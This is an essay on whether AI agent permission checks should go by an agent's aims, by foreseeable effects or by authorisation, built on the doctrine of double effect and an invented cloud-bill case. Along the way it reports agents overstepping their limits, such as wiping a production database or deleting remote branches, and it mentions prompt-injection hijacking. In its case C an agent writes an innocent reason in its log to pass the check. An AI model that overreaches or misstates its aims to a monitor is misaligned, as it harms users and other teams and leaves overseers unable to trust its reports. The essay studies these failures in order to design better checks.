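# Should AI agent permissions track intended aims or foreseeable effects?

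## What an agent permission decides and what it could track

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The programmer Simon Willison defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, similarly defines it as a language model joined to ordinary software that calls and executes external tools. The user supplies the goal, but nobody lists the actions in advance. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action.

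A permission is a decision about whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. Before the action runs, a person, a program or another model checks it and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorisation in systems of several agents, places this check after the agent proposes an action and before the action affects the outside world. The decision can therefore draw on the proposed action, the user's request and some knowledge of the surroundings, but not on the outcome.

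The decision could depend on the agent's aim or on the effects that a competent observer would expect the action to have. The two usually give the same answer, since agents with harmless aims mostly propose harmless actions. They give different answers when a well-meaning agent is about to do damage, or when an agent with a bad aim proposes something that will probably hurt nobody. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over the same distinction in human conduct, between harm that a person intends and harm that a person only foresees. A permission could also track authorisation, meaning what the user, or whoever owns the affected thing, has agreed to.

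When Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, requests permission to check that a program still works, the programmer sees the description "Run the test suite", the command npm test, and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can agree once, agree to all later commands of that form, or refuse. The description gives a purpose, while the command runs whatever script the project keeps under the name "test". That script is normally a set of harmless checks, but it could also include a line that empties a database. A programmer who reads only the description approves a purpose, and would have to open the script first to approve something closer to the effects.

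According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and destroyed a rental-management company's live database and every backup, causing a 30-hour outage. On this account, the agent had no hostile aim, so a check that screened only for bad aims would not have stopped it.

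### Aims, effects and authorisation

An agent's real aim is hard to determine, so a permission check has to use either a stated aim, which the agent or the user declares, or an inferred aim, which an observer attributes to the agent from its behaviour or situation. Either can be wrong. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that a check works from an estimate of what the user intends, and that calling this intent "verified" is misleading. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, accept this limit and define a user's intent by the content of the request, not by the user's unobservable state of mind. Agents present the same difficulty, and they can also generate a plausible reason for almost anything.

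Effects also need to be divided by whether the person acting foresaw them, could have foreseen them, or could not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives an example in which three family members serve rotten meat, none of them intending to make anyone ill. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot, but he could have foreseen the danger because he would have noticed had he paid attention. Carol notices and foresees the danger, but she does not want to buy more meat, so she serves it anyway and hopes that nobody falls ill. Their son Don feeds the meat to his sister without knowing that rotten food makes people sick, so he could not have foreseen the danger, though anyone who knew more about food could have.

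A permission check need not be limited to what the agent knows, so it should use the judgment of the better-informed observer. An effect is therefore foreseeable if a competent observer with the available information would expect it, whether or not the agent did. Don's mistake counts as foreseeable under this definition, even though few people would blame him for it.

Agents make Bob's mistake as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, helping in ways the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake about how far the damage will reach, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Someone may have hijacked it by planting instructions in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's approach is to block the dangerous action whatever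 the reason. This supports looking at effects, because the first two kinds of agent are trying to help and a test of aims would pass them both. Some designs go further and put effects into the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a professional software background set limits for an agent through plain-language rules about consequences.

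Whether an agent's action is authorised depends on more than its aim or its effects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user's grant to an agent as a delegation of part of the user's own authority, under stated conditions. Organisations and the owners of the affected resources add further limits, and an agent can finish the task without staying within them. Anthropic gives an example from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code), and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The aim fitted the request, and the agent presumably expected the effect, but it did not have the user's agreement to that particular deletion. This is called over-reach, which means doing more than anyone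 authorised while trying to help.

### End, means and side effect

An agent's end is what it wants for its own sake, and its means are what it brings about to achieve that end. Its aim includes both. A side effect is any other result of its actions, even one the agent is certain will happen.

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Michael Bratman uses two bombers to illustrate the difference between a means and a side effect. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children inside and so demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children there. Both want to win the war, and both know that children will die. A rough way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work if the result didn't occur. If the school turned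 out to be empty, Strategic Bomber's plan would still work, but Terror Bomber's would fail. According to the doctrine of double effect, this difference can make Strategic Bomber's raid permissible and Terror Bomber's impermissible.

The everyday word "intentionally" is looser than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the case of a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. In the ordinary sense, he poisons the people inside intentionally, even though their poisoning is a foreseen side effect of his job and he neither wants nor intends them any harm.

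### An invented example: the cloud bill

Suppose a user tells an agent to cut the company's cloud bill. The agent finds a group of machines that look idle, and shutting them down would save $4,000. There is a 5% chance that one of them is running another team's job, and losing that job would cost $50,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, which leaves an expected gain of $1,500. Suppose also that the agent and any competent observer agree on these figures.

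In case A, the agent picks the machines because they look idle, and its aim is to lower the bill. If a job stops, that is a side effect, and the plan would go better if the job kept running.

In case B the agent picks the same machines because it hopes to stop the job, which would free computing capacity that it wants for something else. Stopping the job is now a means, even though it is unlikely to happen, just as people buy lottery tickets in order to win despite the long odds. The agent records its real reason in the log.

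Case C is case B with case A's reason written in the log: the machines look idle and the bill will fall.

Three simple permission rules give different results in these cases. The first allows an action if the expected saving exceeds the expected loss. It allows all three cases because the machines and figures are identical. The second rule, based on real aims, blocks any action that aims at harming someone else's work, so it allows A and blocks B and C. Nobody can apply this rule directly, because it requires reliable knowledge of what the agent is really after. The third rule, based on stated aims, relies on the log. It allows A, blocks B, where the agent honestly logged its harmful aim, and allows C, where the agent did not.

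Next, raise the chance of hitting a live job to 30%. The expected loss becomes $15,000, and the shutdown now costs $11,000 more than it saves. (The two sides balance at 8%.)

| What the rule goes by | Chance of stopping a job | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects | 5% | allow | allow | allow |
| Expected effects | 30% | block | block | block |
| Real aim | 5% or 30% | allow | block | block |
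| Stated aim | 5% or 30% | allow | block | allow |

The rule based on stated aims still allows A and C, because the wording of the log hasn't changed. The rule based on real aims also does poorly, since it still allows A, where the agent means no harm but the other team stands to lose a great deal. A careful defender of judging by aims would add a further condition, such as the one in double effect that the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Applying that condition requires someone to estimate effects.

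The decision also depends on whose estimate the rule uses. Suppose the agent puts the chance at 5% because it looked only at the last hour's activity, but a schedule it could have read implies a 30% chance. A rule based on foreseen effects would count an expected loss of $2,500 and allow the shutdown, while a rule based on foreseeable effects would count $15,000 and block it.

The example assumes that cases A and B have the same expected effects. This is true of a single shutdown but may not be true over a week. If the job survives, the agent in case B still aims to get the capacity and may go after other machines, while the agent in case A has finished. Lillehammer (2010) reports in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon grants that intentions have "predictive significance" of this kind. So even a check concerned only with effects could use good evidence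 about aims. The log in case C is not good evidence, so the check would need another source.

The dollar totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The user's team gets the $4,000, and the $50,000 loss falls on somebody else. The user can authorise the agent to switch off the user's own machines but may have no right to authorise even a 5% risk of harm to the other team. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, a user's request can narrow existing authority but never widen it, so an instruction to cut the bill no matter what would give the agent no new power over other people's work. A check that tracked authorisation might refer all three cases to the other team, or to a manager responsible for both. A similar risk arose in an incident in Anthropic's log, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

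### Permission, blame and deliberation

Whether to allow the shutdown is a different question from whom to blame if the job is lost, and both differ from how the agent should deliberate. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that double effect is appealing because people confuse questions of this sort. On Lillehammer's account of the book, Scanlon separates whether a person may do something from whether they decided in the right way. If someone breaks a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because of the promise, and the selfishness is a fault in how they decided. Blame is a further judgement that a person's reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others. Lillehammer doubts that the separation always holds, since deliberately humiliating someone seems wrong precisely because of the reason behind it.

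Separating the permission from later judgements of the agent is useful in the cloud bill example. Suppose the check allows case A at a 5% risk and the job is lost. The permission may still have been reasonable, and the agent may not deserve criticism. The *Consequentialism* entry gives a human parallel, in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. Some utilitarians say she acted wrongly because of how things turned out, but is not to blame. In case B, there is a 95% chance that no job stops, yet an operator who learned of the aim would have good reason to take the agent out of service. Aims can matter a lot in that later judgement even if they played no part in the permission. The permission also doesn't settle who is responsible for a loss, which might be the user, the operator or the company that built the agent.

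Deliberation can follow yet another rule. Many philosophers who judge acts by their consequences do not want people to calculate those consequences before every act, because people miscalculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where a good investment is measured by its total return but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund. An agent might likewise do better by following a simple habit, such as finding out who owns a machine before stopping it, than by estimating the dollar loss each time, even if the permission check weighs expected losses. Existing software allows such a split. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions in Claude Code shape what the model tries to do, but the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, and no instruction to the model changes what those rules allow. A developer could tell an agent to think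 hard about the user's purpose and still give that purpose no weight in the permission check.

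## The doctrine of double effect and the arguments for it

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it over several centuries, and secular philosophers later took it up. Anyone who wants an AI agent's permissions to depend on its aims needs a reason why aims matter, and the doctrine's defenders have offered the most developed ones.

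### Aquinas on self-defence

Historians usually trace the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he considers a person who can fend off an attacker only with force that may kill. Augustine, the main opposing authority, had rejected killing to save one's own life, except by soldiers and public officials. Aquinas replies that a single act can have two results, such as saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that a person may intend one while the other is "beside the intention". He argues that the intention determines the moral character of the act, so a defender who intends only to survive does nothing unlawful.

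Aquinas adds two limits. A defender who uses more violence than the defence requires acts unlawfully, however good the intention. A private person also may not intend the attacker's death, though soldiers and officers of the law may, because they act for the common good. Even they sin if they act from private hatred.

Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) traces the disagreement to the meaning of "intend". If Aquinas uses the word only for a person's final end, he forbids killing for its own sake but lets the defender choose killing as a means of staying alive, which the modern doctrine rules out. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan rejects it, partly because Aquinas allows a public official to intend a criminal's death for the sake of the common good, so in that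 sentence at least "intend" has to cover means. Mangan's argument seems stronger. The choice of reading affects how much the doctrine forbids, since few people kill for the sake of killing and many more might do it to get something else.

### The four conditions

Later writers often quote Mangan's own formulation. A person may perform an action that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

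1. The action in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The conditions on intention and on means overlap, but one is about the person's mind and the other is about how the effects come about. A doctor might give a patient a risky painkiller and hope that it kills him, because she stands to inherit. His death is not the means of relieving his pain, but the doctrine still condemns what she does because she intends the death.

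The doctrine permits an unintended harm only when there is a proportionately serious reason for causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a physician who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The physician may want only to stop the pain, but that is far from a good enough reason to cause a death. Judging proportion also involves more than comparing the size of the good and bad effects. The entry cites a list of factors by Peter Cataldo, a writer on Catholic health care ethics, that includes how bad the effect is, how closely it depends on the act and how certain it is to happen.

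The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 for a further requirement. According to the encyclopedia, he held that people who cause a foreseen harm must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. For instance, a pilot might have to fly lower to aim more accurately, at greater danger to the crew. The older Catholic formulations already told people to avoid the bad effect if they could get the good one without it. Walzer's condition also applies where some harm is unavoidable, and it requires the person who gains from the action to bear part of the burden of making it safer.

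Versions of the doctrine differ in strictness. In the Catholic tradition, no benefit can justify intending the death of an innocent person. Secular versions tend to claim only that a harm needs a stronger justification when it is a means than when it is a side effect. Not every intended harm counts against an action, as when a surgeon removes a leg to save a life or a dentist probes a tooth to find out where it hurts.

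### What the bombers and the trolleys hold constant

Most of the doctrine's appeal comes from pairs of cases. The best known is the pair of pilots already described, the terror bomber and the pilot Bratman calls Strategic Bomber and others call the tactical bomber. This pair has a historical basis. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* reports that in June 1940 British orders required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, the orders told crews to aim at the centre of a city, at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories.

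In the philosophers' version, both pilots want to win the same war, their raids weaken the enemy equally, and the raids are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The pilots differ in the role the deaths play in their plans. If the terror bomber's raid is still worse, neither the number of deaths nor the military gain can explain why.

Di Nucci argues that the two bomber cases leave out too much detail. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. It may therefore be that only one of the pilots has a munitions plant to attack, and readers may be reacting to that difference. In a tighter version, both pilots drop the same bombs on the same plant and differ only in why they do it. This removes the complication but makes the doctrine harder to believe, because it has to permit one of two outwardly identical flights and forbid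 the other. Di Nucci also reports that he found no evidence for the supposed intuition when he tested it experimentally, although the Stanford entry describes the usual verdict on the bombers as widely affirmed.

Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the trolley cases from an example by Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't escape. In one case, a bystander turns a switch and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander pushes someone in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills that person. Many people accept turning the switch and reject the push. Both bystanders kill one person and save five, so the distinction between killing and letting die can't explain the difference. The doctrine offers an explanation, because turning the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, while the push saves them only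 if someone's body blocks the trolley.

That isn't the only possible explanation, since pushing someone also means laying hands on them. Philosophers don't agree on the verdicts either. Thomson later came to think that a bystander may not turn the switch, and Alison McIntyre denies that double effect explains why anyone may turn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that such simplified cases are good precedents for programming self-driving cars. Real drivers may have accepted a risk that pedestrians have not, and the trolley story leaves out such differences.

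The pairs are at best evidence that many people care about the distinction. Whether they are right to care depends on the arguments.

### Anscombe: intention as part of the act

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Christian ethics would collapse without the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. *War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961) starts from the view that some acts, such as murder, are wrong whatever the consequences. If people were as answerable for what they foresee as for what they do, someone who knew they could prevent an innocent person's death only by committing murder would be a murderer either way. They could no longer follow the prohibition and would have to weigh one evil against another.

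*The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) illustrates the argument with a story by Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller, comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one. Jim foresees that all twenty will die if he refuses, but in refusing he would not be aiming at their deaths or using them to achieve anything. Anscombe's view implies that he should refuse, and that refusing would not make him a murderer.

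On Cavanaugh's reading, Anscombe holds that the intention gives an act its character, while merely foreseen results are consequences of it. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) she describes a man who is responsible for supporting a child. He might stop paying because he no longer wants to, or to force somebody else to pay. Or he might go to prison rather than do something disgraceful, and so stop paying. The child loses the money in all three cases, but in the prison case the man's act is a refusal to do something disgraceful, and the loss of support follows from it. If he gives that loss the same weight as deliberately withdrawing support, he may decide that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil. Anscombe thinks that once he reasons like this, he has only the expected results left to consider, and he could talk himself into something much worse.

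Anscombe was equally critical of people who abuse the doctrine. She blamed the abuse on a theory, dominant since the seventeenth century, that an intention is an inner event a person can produce at will. If that were true, you could make an action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. One of her examples is a servant who holds the ladder for his criminal master and tells himself that he is only trying to keep his job. Anscombe answers that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. An agent that shuts down machines to stop a job therefore intends to stop the job, even if its log records only the savings, as in case C of the cloud bill.

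Anscombe's main argument will persuade people who already accept absolute prohibitions, but Cavanaugh concedes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will not see it as an argument at all. It also leaves largely open when a person may cause a death that they foresee. The "principle of side-effects" that Anscombe proposed in 1982 holds only that the ban on murder does not cover every death that a person causes without intending it. If it did, nobody could build roads or send ships to sea, because some deaths are predictable. Cavanaugh suggests, from her examples, that the death should be remote or uncertain. An airline may operate although it knows that some flight will crash some day. He would call it murder if the airline sent out a particular plane knowing that it would crash, even though the airline's intentions are the same in both cases and only what it foresees is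 different.

### Bratman and Nagel: what it means to aim at a harm

According to Bratman, an intention requires further planning about how to carry it out and rules out conflicting plans. For example, someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to reach the airport and can't also accept a dinner invitation for that evening.

Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, so he has to plan for their deaths. He needs to know when the school is full and which bombs will destroy it. He would have to reject a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, because it would spoil his plan. If the children moved to another building, he would change his target. Strategic Bomber expects the children to die but doesn't have to plan for their deaths. If they left, he would still bomb the plant, and he has no reason to reject a troop movement that would get them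 out of the way.

In the passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, Bratman says his main interest is the commonsense psychology behind the moral principle, and that a person can accept one without the other. His account is still useful for permissions because it makes an aim partly visible in behaviour. Suppose both cloud-bill agents learn that the other team's job has moved to a different machine. The agent in case A still shuts down the idle machines because they cost money. The agent in case B leaves them running and targets the job on its new machine. An observer could tell the two apart without reading either log. But the first proposed shutdown looks the same from either agent, so the check would need earlier behaviour to go on, or a simulation in which it could move the job and watch how the agent responds.

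The philosopher Thomas Nagel turned a similar idea into a moral argument in *The Limits of Objectivity*, a set of lectures from 1979. He asks what distinguishes aiming at a result from knowingly producing it, and answers that an aim guides action. If the result starts to slip away, the person aiming at it adjusts to bring it back. Someone who aims at an evil, even as a means, must therefore be ready to adjust their actions to keep the evil going. Nagel describes such a person as "swimming head-on against the normative current", because evil by its nature ought to repel us, and if it guides our actions at all, it should guide them towards getting rid of it.

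Nagel gives the example of someone who twists a child's arm to get help for injured friends. When the child cries out that it hurts, the pain is a reason to stop, but it is also the twister's reason to continue. If it didn't hurt, the twister would twist harder. Someone who merely foresaw the pain would have no reason to do that.

Nagel then raises an objection to his own account. The twister causes pain only as a means to rescuing the friends, a good that outweighs the pain, so it is unclear why it should matter morally that the immediate aim is bad. Nagel doesn't claim to refute this. He says that from the outside, a person chooses between states of the world, and it seems rational to pick the best one, but from the inside, a person chooses actions, and this action consists in hurting the child. He thinks both standpoints belong to human beings and regards their conflict as a true dilemma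 with no natural resolution.

That answer makes his argument harder to apply to a permission check. The check assesses somebody else's proposed action from outside, and Nagel grants that from this standpoint the overall result seems decisive. He extends the constraint to a person who deliberately permits a harm, but his example is someone who permits it for the same end. A company whose check lets case B through does not share the agent's aim of stopping the job. So Nagel's argument, if sound, gives the agent in case B a reason not to act, but a further premise is needed to show that the check should block an agent because it has such a reason. One plausible premise is that an agent with a harmful aim will keep adjusting until it succeeds, but that is a prediction about effects.

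### Quinn: using people

Warren Quinn reworked the doctrine so that it no longer depends on an intention to harm. He was responding to Jonathan Bennett's argument that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, and so may not strictly intend their deaths. This difficulty, called the problem of closeness, affects every version of the doctrine. Quinn tries to avoid it by asking whether the victims are harmed because the agent deliberately involved them in something to further a purpose through their involvement. If so, he calls it direct agency. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he plainly intends the blast to hit the civilians. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians near the plant, so he harms them through indirect agency. Quinn holds that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, but can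 still be permissible if the benefit is large enough.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine on roughly Kantian grounds. He argues that harmful direct agency not only harms the victim but also offensively presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes this attitude as seeing the victims as existing, there and then, for those purposes. The tactical bomber may give civilian lives too little weight, but he does not treat the civilians as material for his plan.

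If the wrong lies in using people who have not agreed to it, consent should make a difference. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case in which officials promote a vaccine against a lethal epidemic, knowing that about one recipient in ten thousand will die of it. Although the deaths seem to be a side effect, this could be direct agency by Quinn's definition, because the officials deliberately involve the people who die, as they do all recipients, in order to stop the disease spreading. The entry suggests that it may matter whether the recipients willingly accepted the risk. Quinn's defence of double effect comes closest to authorisation, because he objects to treating people as available when they have not made themselves available.

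The definition has trouble with some ordinary cases. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) points out that a summons for jury duty deliberately involves someone in a plan and takes away some of their liberty. Quinn replies that direct agency counts against an act only if the act would infringe a right anyway. McMahan answers with an example in which you ask your rich uncle to run out in a storm and close your car windows, with a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him. In one version you just want the windows closed, and in the other you are his heir and hope the lightning will kill him. The request infringes no right in either version, so Quinn has to treat the two alike, but McMahan thinks the heir's request is clearly worse.

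Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, raise a different objection. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is there, so Jack sends him away with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. On the way, Sam dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack meets the definition of harmful direct agency because he involved Sam in his plan, violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam came to harm. Yet Jack neither foresaw the harm nor aimed at it. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless later required, in their version of the principle, that the agent foresee the harm.

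Quinn's version also no longer accounts for self-defence, the doctrine's original example. A defender who deliberately uses lethal force on an attacker involves the attacker in the plan in just the way Quinn describes. If self-defence is permissible, the reason can't be that the attacker's death is a side effect.

### The conditions applied to the cloud bill

In case A of the cloud bill the agent wants only the saving, while in case B it hopes to stop the other team's job. The job is worth $50,000 in both. Mangan's conditions give these results:

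| Condition | Case A, 5% risk | Case A, 30% risk | Case B, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action good or indifferent in itself | met | met | met |
| Bad effect not intended | met | met | not met |
| Bad effect not the means | met | met | not met |
| Proportionate reason | met ($4,000 against $2,500) | not met ($4,000 against $15,000) | met on the same figures as case A |
| Result | allow | block | block |

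The top row depends on the assumption that switching off idle machines is innocent. That is doubtful if one of the machines belongs to another team, and the conditions have no obvious place for the owner's agreement. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about medicine, where a patient's consent does not fit naturally into a weighing of harms and benefits.

A stopped computing job is also less serious than a death, so an absolute ban on intending it seems too strong. A non-absolute version could multiply an expected loss when the agent intends it. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is $2,500, so any multiplier above 1.6 makes the weighted loss greater than the $4,000 saving and blocks case B. A multiplier of 1.5 gives a weighted loss of $3,750, which would allow it. The doctrine does not specify which multiplier is right.

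Walzer's condition could change the result for case A as well. Suppose the agent can wait while the other team checks its machines. Waiting would reduce the saving by $2,500 and cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The expected gain would then be $1,500 − $500 = $1,000, compared with $1,500 for an immediate shutdown. Under a rule based only on the totals, the agent should go ahead now. Under Walzer's condition, it might well have to wait, because the user's team would get the extra money while another team carried the extra risk. How much a person must give up is again a matter of judgement.

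A check that applied double effect would therefore need information about the agent's aim, how the good result was supposed to come about, and how likely and serious the harm was. Without the forecast of harm, it would allow case A at a 30% risk, and without the aim, it would allow case B at 5%. Programs that apply the doctrine also need both kinds of information. The forecast can come from machine records or the other team, so it doesn't have to depend on what the agent believes. The aim is harder to establish, and a check that relied on the agent's own log for it would pass case C on all four conditions.

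## Objections to judging permissibility by intention

### Redescribing the aim

The agent in case C of the cloud bill passes all four of Mangan's conditions by writing an innocent reason in its log. Seventeenth-century critics of the Jesuits complained that people could get around moral rules in much the same way. Blaise Pascal satirised the order in his *Provincial Letters*. In *Letter VII* (1656), the narrator asks a friendly monk how the Jesuit casuists, theologians who applied moral rules to particular cases, deal with gentlemen who feel bound to avenge an insult. The monk explains a method called "directing the intention". If a confessor can't stop someone from doing a forbidden thing, he can at least supply a permissible end for it. For instance, a gentleman who is slapped may not hit back for revenge, but he may draw his sword to save his honour.

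The monk quotes the casuist Hurtado de Mendoza on a gentleman whom people will think a coward if he refuses a duel. The gentleman may go to the appointed place, provided he goes to take a walk and to defend himself if attacked. He hasn't accepted the challenge, because accepting requires an express intention to fight, and he never had one. Another casuist allows a son to wish for his father's death as long as he wishes it for the profit and not out of dislike.

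The monk in Pascal's letter says his order never lets anybody sin purely for the sake of sinning. This limit rules out very little, because people who do wrong usually want something from it. He later describes a more effective one. Some casuists held that a man may in theory kill a person who slanders him, but they advised against it in practice because there would be too many killings and the state would suffer. Pascal's narrator is shocked that they forbid it only as a matter of policy. The casuists had let people choose their own account of their aims, so they could appeal only to effects. Pascal was an opponent picking out damaging passages, so his letter is weak evidence of what ordinary confessors taught, but the objection works even if few people abused the method.

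Anscombe defended double effect and still thought this kind of abuse common in 1961. She knew of a Catholic schoolboy whose teacher had told him that the victims at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were in the bombs' way only by accident. She blamed the theory that people can produce intentions at will. Her 1957 book *Intention* had already set out an alternative, which begins with what a man does and asks why he is doing it. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* quotes her description of the view she opposes, that we can learn a man's intentions only by looking into the contents of his mind. For example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and he pumps to fill the house's water tank. The answers to "why?" run in order from means to end. He can't remove a middle step by declaring that he doesn't intend it, because the earlier steps would then have no point.

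A side effect has no place in that order. Cavanaugh quotes Anscombe, who defines a result as voluntary but not intentional when the person knew it would accompany the action and could have prevented it by giving up the action, but the question "Why?" doesn't apply to it. The man at the pump may know that the handle squeaks, but he isn't making it squeak for any reason.

This answers Hurtado's duellist well. A man who only wanted a walk would have no reason to take it at the place his challenger had named, and some reason to go elsewhere. It also gives a permission check more evidence in case C, where the log records only that the machines looked idle. If the agent's earlier commands showed that it searched for the other team's job before it looked at any costs, or passed over another group of machines that were just as idle and more expensive, the logged reason wouldn't explain those choices.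 The reply fails when a harmful agent does exactly what a harmless one would have done, because the actions then fit both accounts equally well.

### Closeness

Hurtado's duellist misdescribes what he is doing, but a different difficulty arises when people describe their plans accurately. In a 1967 article on abortion, Philippa Foot imagined a party of cavers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They might use it and say that they meant only to blast him out of the opening, and that his death was a foreseen side effect. Foot thought that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this claim, but would have trouble explaining how close a result must be to what people are literally aiming at before it counts as part of the aim.

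Jonathan Bennett made this objection in his Tanner Lectures, published in 1981. His terror bomber wants to demoralise the enemy, so he needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they could then get up and go home, so their deaths are a side effect by the rough test for a means given earlier. By that test, the doctrine's clearest example of an intended killing is not an intended killing, even though the bomber is honest about his aims.

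It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with this. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, tests the two obvious answers on a pair of medical cases. One doctor saves a pregnant woman by removing her cancerous womb, which also kills the foetus. Another saves a woman in labour by crushing the skull of a foetus trapped in the birth canal. Catholic writers have traditionally permitted the first operation and forbidden the second, arguing that the second doctor intends the death. Suppose the second doctor replies that she intended only to crush the skull. A critic can't answer that crushing it was bound to cause death, because removing the womb was too. Nor can the critic say that crushing a skull means killing, because crushing a skull doesn't logically entail killing. Roughley concludes that the obstetric case is a dubious use of the doctrine and that the case of the bombers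 is more straightforward, at least on the face of it, but Bennett's argument is a reason to doubt that it is.

Anscombe anticipated part of the problem. She granted that it can be hard to separate a means from something incidental to it but inseparable in the circumstances, and answered with Dr Johnson's remark that twilight doesn't stop anyone telling day from night. That is a fair answer about borderline cases, which a permission check could refer to a person. It doesn't answer Bennett, who claims that the difficulty arises even in seemingly clear cases.

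Quinn's repair, described earlier, is to judge the bomber by whether he deliberately involves the victims in his plan rather than by whether he intends their deaths. The bomber needs the civilians to be in the blast, whatever he thinks about their dying, so Bennett's argument no longer helps him. However, Quinn's version no longer covers some of the doctrine's traditional applications, including self-defence and the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. On the older doctrine, the soldier intends only to block the explosion, but on Quinn's version he plainly involves himself in his own plan. This may be a smaller loss than it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Shelly Kagan that if somebody else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm, and we should say the same of the soldier.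 If Kagan is right, double effect never explained why the soldier's sacrifice was permissible.

William FitzPatrick argued in 2006 that Quinn's version has its own shortcomings and needs some notion of closeness to overcome them. He kept the original distinction and tried to define closeness. On his account, a harm is too close to what a person intends to count as merely foreseen if the intended state of affairs constitutes the harm, but not if it only causes the harm. Blowing a man to pieces, for example, constitutes his death in the circumstances rather than causing it as a later event. The terror bomber intends the blast to tear into the civilians to make them look dead, so he can't claim that he merely foresaw killing them. The tactical bomber intends to destroy a factory, which doesn't constitute anybody's death.

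This repair works less well when the harm comes later. A terror bomber might use a gas that makes people collapse at once and kills them an hour afterwards. The collapse is all he needs, and it causes the deaths without constituting them. He would therefore not count as intending the deaths, even if the gas were always fatal. Few people who object to terror bombing would think the extra hour made such a difference. Applying FitzPatrick's account also requires judging what constitutes what, which seems no easier for the crushed skull than the original question was.

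Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless (2014) kept Quinn's distinction but limited where it applies. In the version that the encyclopedia quotes, the principle applies only when the good can't be achieved without some harm, the agent foresees the harm, and the two options are otherwise equal. Harmful direct agency then needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The foresight requirement excludes the case of Jack, who could not have expected the drunk driver when he sent Sam out of the library. But the principle now covers fewer cases. It doesn't apply to an agent that failed to foresee a harm, which is awkward when the agent could easily have found out.

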